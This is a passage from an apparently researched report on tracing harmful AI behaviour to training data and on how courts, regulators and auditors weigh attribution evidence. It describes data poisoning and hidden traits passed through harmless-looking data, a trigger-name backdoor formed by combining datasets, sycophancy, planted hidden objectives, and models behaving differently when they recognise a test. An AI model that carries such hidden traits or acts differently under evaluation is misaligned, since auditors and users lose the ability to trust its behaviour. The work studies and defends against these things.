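| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 | $320 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 | $500 |
| Random choice | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 | – |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful rate by 63 per cent without measurably harming the model's mathematics or instruction-following. Removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. This is good evidence that the selected pairs helped to cause the behaviour. However, the probe was not better at every size, and its $30 cost excludes building the probe and retraining the model.

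Swapping the accepted and rejected answers cut the rate by 78 per cent, but doing the same to randomly chosen pairs achieved almost half of that reduction, possibly because so many wrong labels weaken preference training in general. The model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5 to about 68 per cent in both cases.

The random removals also give a rough measure of the noise, with results from 6.67 to 8.18 per cent. The study's confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. The probe's 2.86 per cent is too far below the random results to dismiss as noise, but its difference from LESS's best result of 3.10 per cent could easily be noise.

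The paper says that its method of clustering prompts and training pairs found the behaviour. According to Goodfire, however, the researchers first noticed it in a collection of real conversations, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it. The evidence is much stronger for tracing a known behaviour than for discovering an unknown one.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

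Influence functions usually start from a particular answer, so they can pick out training examples that merely share its vocabulary. In one test, a model gave advice about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, and the influence function picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

*Concept Influence* addresses this by tracing an internal direction that represents a trait, such as malice or flattery. It keeps the influence formula but replaces the output f with

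f = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the model's activation on a test prompt x and v is the direction for the trait. For the revenge example, this highlighted data about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 1,170 seconds, about the same as the 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function. Neither figure includes the time spent on the curvature matrix. Two faster approximations leave out the gradients. The vector filter, which scores a training answer by v · a, took 57 seconds. Projection difference took 142 seconds because it also subtracts the score of the answer the model would have given anyway.

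Suppose v = (0.6, 0.1), a training answer has the activation (0.9, 0.2), and the model's own answer has (0.8, 0.2). The vector filter gives the training answer 0.56, which looks high. The model's own answer scores 0.50, so the projection difference is only 0.06. Training on this example would probably teach the model little new.

The researchers tested the rankings on four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another model rate its malice from 0 to 100. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced a rating of about 1, but training on a small, high-scoring part of it produced about 10. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on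 the faulty mathematics, which has little visible connection with malice.

On a set of real conversations, however, the vector filter did best. Training on all the conversations raised the malice rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the filter ranked safest gave a rating of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score as the full set. *Concept Influence* therefore recommends the fast methods when the training data resemble the behaviour being investigated, and gradients when they don't.

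### Why retraining is the decisive test

A ranking of training data is a prediction of how the model would behave without certain data, and retraining without that data tests the prediction. Even the teams that found a hidden objective by searching training documents had found only text about the behaviour. To show that those documents caused it, someone would have to train the model without them.

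A method for ranking training data can look accurate even if it doesn't measure what taught the behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the ones that earn high rewards. Nautiyal planted a habit of answering one nonsense word with another, then tried to find the attempts that had taught it. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without using any information about the habit, was more than four times as accurate as chance. It matched or beat the best method aimed at the habit in two of three training runs.

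In a closely matched set-up, Nautiyal removed the attempts that had earned the planted reward and retrained the model. The habit became 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of random attempts had no effect. The model was small and the habit artificial, but the comparison shows that the attempts that earned the planted reward helped cause the habit, which the rankings could not show.

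A small change in behaviour after removing examples and retraining doesn't show that the remaining data is harmless. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to a broader set of questions were misaligned. They retrained the model 12 times for each filter they tested. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing a random fifth barely changed it. Yet training on a random 5 per cent of the examples produced about the full rate, so most of the bad advice was replaceable, like the identical examples A and B in the toy model.

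The most influential examples also differed between models. A retraining test on one model is therefore weak evidence about which examples caused the harmful behaviour in another, even if both were trained on the same dataset.

Some behaviours may not come from any group of training examples small enough to remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing up to 60,000 examples chosen by probe-based attribution only weakly affected sycophancy, although the same approach reduced other behaviours. If thousands of preference pairs each reward agreement slightly, the developer may have to change how it selects preferred answers instead of removing particular examples.

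### Harmful traits in harmless-looking data

Anyone who read the highest-ranked pairs in the OLMo 2 data could see what was wrong with them, but in other cases reading the data would not help. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even if the output is unrelated to the trait.

A fuller version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes a model that preferred owls and generated lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misalignment could spread in the same way. When another model was trained on filtered numbers from a misaligned model, about 10 per cent of its answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the comparison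 models. Filtered solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect.

In these experiments, the trait passed on reliably only when both models came from the same base model or closely matched ones. A supplier's dataset could therefore be harmless to one customer and harmful to another. Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary text can carry a trait between models with different architectures.

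A toxicity rating can't detect a trait in a list of numbers. A record of which model generated the list might at least give evaluators reason to suspect one, so Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations examine where data and models came from. Copyright owners need evidence of provenance to prove that their work was used, and such evidence could be just as important for tracing harmful behaviour.

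### Two datasets that are harmless apart

Screening each dataset separately can also miss a danger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, combined a tainted dataset with a clean one of the same kind. In one experiment with a harmless trait, a model trained on either dataset alone never answered ordinary questions in German, but a model trained on both did so 72 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a certain name, and never when it contained other names. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the share of misaligned answers under a particular instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

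The proposed explanation is that the tainted examples always contain both a task and a cue, so they give the model no basis for linking the trait to the cue rather than the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the cue or the trait, provide that basis. Clarke and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning on small language models, so nobody yet knows how often such links form by accident in large ones.

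The German experiment shows the opposite pattern to the toy model's duplicates. Removing either dataset lowers the rate from 72 per cent to zero, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 72 points, and the two effects add up to twice the total. The Shapley value gives each dataset 36 points. By both measures, the clean and tainted data contributed equally, though the clean data's supplier did nothing wrong.

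### From cause to responsibility

No attribution score can correct this, because the clean data really was a cause. Responsibility depends on more than causation. In negligence law, roughly, a defendant is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, if it owed a duty of care and the harm was foreseeable. Product liability may not require carelessness, but a claimant must usually show that the product was defective.

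Suppose a company builds a writing app on a model with OLMo 2's habit, and the app adds "(no more than 50 words)" to every request. A user asks for false claims about a competitor, the app writes them, and the competitor loses customers. The harm probably would not have happened without the mislabelled pairs, the developer's decision to train on them, the app's word limit and the user's request. All four are causes, but the people behind them are not equally to blame.

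In OLMo 2's case, the 20 models supplied answers, and the grading process determined which were preferred. A data supplier in that position has a good defence unless it promised to exclude harmful answers or concealed a problem it knew about. The rankings also don't reliably identify which supplier is responsible. The four most over-represented sources on the probe's list were two InternLM and two Gemma models, while the toxicity rating picked out four others, from the Yi, Tulu, Mistral and MPT families. Removing all pairs involving the first four models lowered the harmful rate to 2.33 per cent, and doing the same for the other four lowered it to 3.03 per cent. Xiao and Aranguri report no comparison with removing four sources chosen at random. Even for the most over-represented model on the probe's list, fewer than 2 per cent of its accepted answers were among the top 3,000 pairs.

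The developer chooses the data and the grading rule, and is usually the only party able to test the mixture before release. It might not have foreseen that a word limit would matter, but it could more easily have foreseen that a grader meant to pick good answers would sometimes choose a compliant answer over a refusal. The toxicity rating supports this point because it required no knowledge of the word-limit problem. For about $500, it found 30,000 pairs whose removal cut the harmful rate by more than half. This suggests that such screening is an affordable precaution, although a court would have to ask what developers knew and what screening cost at the time of training.

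The same screening would not have caught a subliminal trait, so a duty of care in such cases would have to cover the source of the data and tests of the finished model. Now that these experiments have been published, a developer that trains on the output of a related model it knows to be misaligned will find it harder to claim that the result was unforeseeable.

The app company that deployed the model had little reason to suspect a word limit, so its causal contribution alone is a weak reason to blame it. There would be better grounds for blame if the developer had warned the company, or if the company had ignored complaints about similar messages. A deployer that fine-tunes the model on its own data takes on some of the developer's responsibilities, including the need to test the results of the combined training.

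### What a data trace adds to an incident inquiry

If the developer blames harmful behaviour on an unusually clever user, a trace can show that ordinary formatting instructions produce the same behaviour and that the training data made it more likely. The trace can also identify other models that may need testing because they were trained on the same pairs. Retraining can show whether a proposed repair works.

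A trace is less informative about the particular message that caused harm. Removing the probe's 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, or by 57 per cent compared with random removal. Because requests differ, neither figure is the probability that the pairs caused this message. Lawyers face the same difficulty when one patient sues over a chemical that raises the rate of a common cancer.

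An inquiry can get closer to establishing whether the pairs were necessary for the message by running the actual request many times on the original model and the model retrained without them, with the app's word limit in place. If the original complied in 95 of 100 runs and the retrained model in 5, the pairs were very probably necessary. If the retrained model still complied in 90, they probably were not, even though removing them made the model safer overall.

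Tracing harmful behaviour this way requires the training data, the training code and a copy of the model from before the relevant stage. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo because it was the only recent, competitive open model family whose developer had released such materials. For a closed model, the developer would have to preserve them and either hand them over or run the tests under supervision.

It would also need contracts, test reports, warnings to customers and the record of who approved the release. If an engineer had reported the word-limit problem before launch, that report would be better evidence of fault than any ranking of the training pairs.

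## How should courts, regulators and auditors test attribution evidence?

Judges, regulators and companies that commission audits usually can't repeat the calculations in an attribution report. They can still check much of the report, because many mistakes occur when the expert measures something other than what the parties dispute.

### Checking one report

Suppose recruitment software rejected a 58-year-old applicant in March, and she says the reason was her age. The employer's expert replies that age lowered applicants' scores by an average of only 1 point out of 100. The expert calculated this from 10,000 applications, using the version of the software running in September.

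A judge should first write down the disputed fact in a sentence that doesn't mention attribution, such as "the software rejected her because of her age". The judge can then turn it into a testable counterfactual by asking whether the March version of the software would have accepted her if her application had given her age as 38. Her graduation year and 30 years of experience also reveal her age. The judge should decide whether the test should change those too before anyone runs it, because that is partly a legal question.

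Some disputed facts, such as whether a developer downloaded a book, imply no counterfactual, and the judge should ask for records instead.

The judge should also check that the expert measured the right person, work or model version. Here the expert got the person and the model version wrong. An average over 10,000 people is weak evidence about one of them. If the software deducts 50 points from everyone over 55, and they make up 2 per cent of applicants, the average effect is 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, which is what the expert found. The September version may also treat age differently from the March version.

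If the expert measured the right thing, the judge needs to know how often the method is wrong. In a known-answer test, someone prepares copies of the software, some with an age penalty and some without, and the expert applies the method without knowing which are which. The results give two error rates, one for missed penalties and one for false alarms. The planted penalties should resemble the suspected one, because a method that detects a penalty on every older applicant might miss one that applies only to older applicants with career breaks.

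The judge should also ask for the result of a rival method. The obvious one here is to resubmit her application with a different age. If the two results conflict, the expert should explain whether the methods measure different quantities or one of them is wrong.

Finally, the judge should ask who chose the method, the settings and the comparison data, and what else they tried. Suppose an expert tries 20 settings, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing the software, and submits the most favourable result. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one setting clears it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Similar settings tend to make the same errors, so the real figure would be lower but still above the 5 per cent in the expert's report. An expert can avoid this problem by filing the analysis plan before running the analysis.

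### Three failures with different remedies

Evidence can be accurate but irrelevant to the question at issue, as an attribution of CK's favourable credit score would have been in the Austrian phone contract case. Courts, regulators and auditors should exclude such evidence or give it no weight, and ask for a different measurement.

An expert can also address the right question with a method that nobody has validated, for example by reporting a royalty percentage without error rates. A court could give the expert time to run a known-answer test before deciding whether to admit the report.

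Validation doesn't help when an interested party has selected one valid answer from several. A lender, for example, could pick reference data that hide a penalty for women. The remedy is to make the party disclose its other results or to have somebody else choose the settings. Selection can also hurt the party that does it, as when GEMA lost its claim under the right of making available partly because it had filed only one recording of each song.

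In the CK and GEMA cases, the courts assessed a company's explanation or a model's outputs, and neither had to rule on a computed influence score or saliency map. A witness at a January 2026 hearing on American evidence rules had searched for cases in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts. That search didn't cover attribution reports presented by experts, so it doesn't show how judges have treated them.

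### How often is an alarm right?

Even a validated test can mislead someone who ignores how common the fault is. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models for a fault that 2 per cent of them have. The test detects 95 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Sound models | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
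| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are correct, or about 28 per cent. The general formula is

P(fault | alarm) = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

where s is the test's sensitivity (its detection rate), f is its false-positive rate and b is the base rate, the share of tested models that have the fault. A vendor could truthfully call this test 95 per cent accurate, and an official who took that as the chance that a flagged model was faulty would be badly wrong. The test is much better at clearing models, because only about 1 in 930 of those it doesn't flag is faulty.

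The base rate depends on why somebody tested the model. If the regulator tests only models that employees have complained about, and 30 per cent of those are faulty, 89 per cent of alarms are correct. With these error rates, most alarms are correct only if the base rate is above 5 per cent. Nobody knows the base rate for hidden objectives, so an auditor should show how the conclusion changes over a plausible range.

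A second test of the 680 flagged models would raise the share of correct alarms to 88 per cent if its errors were independent of the first test's, but they may not be. A membership test that mistakes a near-copy of a news story for the original will probably make the same mistake when rerun.

The error rates are estimates. If the 5 per cent came from one false alarm among 20 sound models, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.1 and 25 per cent. The share of alarms that are correct could then be between 7 and 94 per cent. A report that gives an error rate should also give the number of cases behind it.

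A regulator can use a cheap, imperfect test to decide what to investigate, provided it doesn't treat an alarm as proof. If a test's alarms are right 28 per cent of the time, an alarm is poor grounds for a fine but may be a good reason to demand the developer's records.

### What American evidence law requires

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises its four requirements: the testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated these requirements as questions for the jury. A 2023 amendment therefore clarified that the party offering the expert must show the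 judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements before the jury hears it.

These requirements cover much of the procedure above. An influence score doesn't help the jury decide whether a download took place, and a method without a known error rate may not count as reliable. If the employer's expert used the September software to explain a decision made in March, the judge could find that the expert had not applied the method reliably to the case.

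Rule 702 deals less well with selection, because an expert can apply a reliable method properly while choosing settings that favor the client. Federal civil procedure generally protects drafts of expert reports and the work of consultants who won't testify, so a party could commission five analyses and submit one. Opponents can ask the expert about alternative settings on cross-examination, or test them if they have access to the model. It is also unclear how much of an expert's work with AI the other side may see. Only a handful of courts have ruled on which of an expert's prompts and other AI-related work can enter the record, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

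Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI tool, but it does not clearly apply when somebody offers the tool's output without an expert. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees this as the real gap. His abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Similarly, a bank manager might offer a printout of a dashboard of feature scores without knowing how the software produced them.

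Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It went out for public comment in August 2025. The Justice Department opposed it as unnecessary, while some litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the proposal but didn't recommend it for adoption or further comment. Baker Botts reports that experts at a 15 October meeting struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Feature scores illustrate this difficulty, since ordinary arithmetic produces them from an AI model's outputs. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking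 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

The May redraft is still useful as a checklist. Its explanatory note suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. Judges should also consider whether the opponent has access to the system and enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. However, an expert could still show reliability by describing how developers trained the system and producing validation studies that found a low error rate. This approach seems right for attribution too, where a known-answer test can be more informative than an expert's account of the mathematics.

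### Experts who work for the court

A judge who gets conflicting attribution reports can appoint an independent expert. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows this and lets both sides question the expert, but judges seldom use it. Courts in Austria and Germany appoint experts more routinely. The Vienna court appointed one in CK's case, although the Munich court refused Suno's request for expert evidence on storage.

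Appointing the expert is most valuable before anyone has run the analysis, because the expert can then agree the counterfactual, the model version and the settings with both parties while neither knows which choices will favour it. If the expert is appointed afterwards, the judge mostly gets a third opinion.

The appointed expert's method needs the same known-answer test as anyone else's, because an independent expert can still use an inaccurate method. The costs can also be high. Commentators on Rule 707 worried that having to hire technical experts would favour wealthy litigants, and the same concern applies to attribution reports. In the recruitment case, resubmitting one application might cost almost nothing, so a judge should try that before paying for a study of the model's internals.

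### When one side holds the data

A claimant normally has to prove her case, but the developer usually holds the training data, the old model versions and the logs. Without them she often can't run the right test. A rule that dismisses her claim for lack of evidence would reward developers for keeping poor records or none.

Requiring developers to disprove every allegation would instead be unfair to developers, since anyone could make one search its data by naming a book. A two-stage burden avoids both problems. The claimant first produces some evidence, such as an extracted passage or a positive screening test, and the developer then has to disclose its records or disprove the allegation. The evidence committee's working draft on deepfakes has this structure. According to Furman, a party who calls a recording fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and the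 party offering the recording would then have to show that it was probably genuine.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. A claimant who makes a plausible case over an injury, damaged property or lost data can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive doesn't cover copyright infringement or a refused loan. For copyright, the proposed US TRAIN Act would create a similar presumption against developers who ignore a subpoena.

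Missing records are harder to deal with than withheld ones. A US federal court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deletes old versions before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit may face no penalty, so rules about keeping records matter as much as rules about disclosing them.

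### What an auditor can't learn from questions alone

The access an auditor has determines which kinds of attribution they can use:

| Measurement | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Input attribution by changing the input | Ability to query the right model version |
| Input attribution by gradients | Gradients as well as outputs |
| Component or parameter attribution | Ability to read and alter activations or weights |
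| Training-data attribution checked by retraining | Training data, code and settings |
| Provenance evidence | Download logs, file lists and other records |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), black-box access means that an auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its data, code and internal test results.

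They argue that black-box tests can reveal a failure but can't prove that none exists, because no finite number of queries covers every input. Black-box tests also can't separate a model from the filters around it, or show which data or design decision led to a problem.

To illustrate what internal access adds, Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples, but with access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell whether a user has identified as conservative or liberal. If the activations don't contain that information, the model can't be using it. A classifier's failure to find it would be stronger evidence against flattery than a set of neutral answers, but the classifier might fail because it is too simple to find information that is there. The auditor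 would need to show that the classifier finds political identity in a model known to represent it.

*AuditBench* has since weakened the general case for internal access, because the most successful tools for finding planted behaviours needed only the model's text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system with less risk than deeper access. The paper overstates this evidence by describing the results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test. But auditors do need to query the model itself, because documents alone can't show how it behaves.

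Both papers can be right, because they address different claims. Querying a hiring model may be enough to show that it penalises a name, but an auditor needs the data to attribute the penalty to a dataset. Casper and colleagues reasonably ask auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers can't otherwise tell which problems a clean result rules out.

### Confidentiality and security

Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. This is a serious concern, because a company can't recall stolen weights, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that makers of proprietary forensic tools are also reluctant to reveal their methods, although a hearing on reliability would probably require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data.

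Auditors rarely need their own copy of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model. Every technique they list for testing a model's behaviour or internals would work through this interface. It needs careful design, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some intermediate calculations. Casper and colleagues also suggest a procedure for developers to contest particular requests. Auditors could also work inside a secure facility, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest.

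These safeguards make a blanket refusal hard to justify. A court can keep the material from the public and the claimant while letting an expert examine it, much as the Court of Justice required for trade secrets in CK's case. If a vendor won't let even a court's expert validate its tool, the court should give the tool's results little weight.

### Access under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, provides for some of this access (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

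For models that pose systemic risks, signatories to the code agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own. They must give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data and enough time to work, and the code suggests at least 20 working days in most cases. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test queries without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

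The commitment lets a developer skip outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. The words "where appropriate" leave room for argument over access to internals. The code gives these rights to evaluators of systemic risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control, so a novelist or a rejected job applicant can't use it to obtain a model.

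The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, including independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, so it would have some incentive to answer fully and truthfully if the Office asked in writing which analyses it ran and discarded.

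The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). A unit of that size can't repeat every developer's analysis. It could require a known-answer test and a list of discarded results with each report, and save its own evaluations for cases where the answers are missing or inconsistent.
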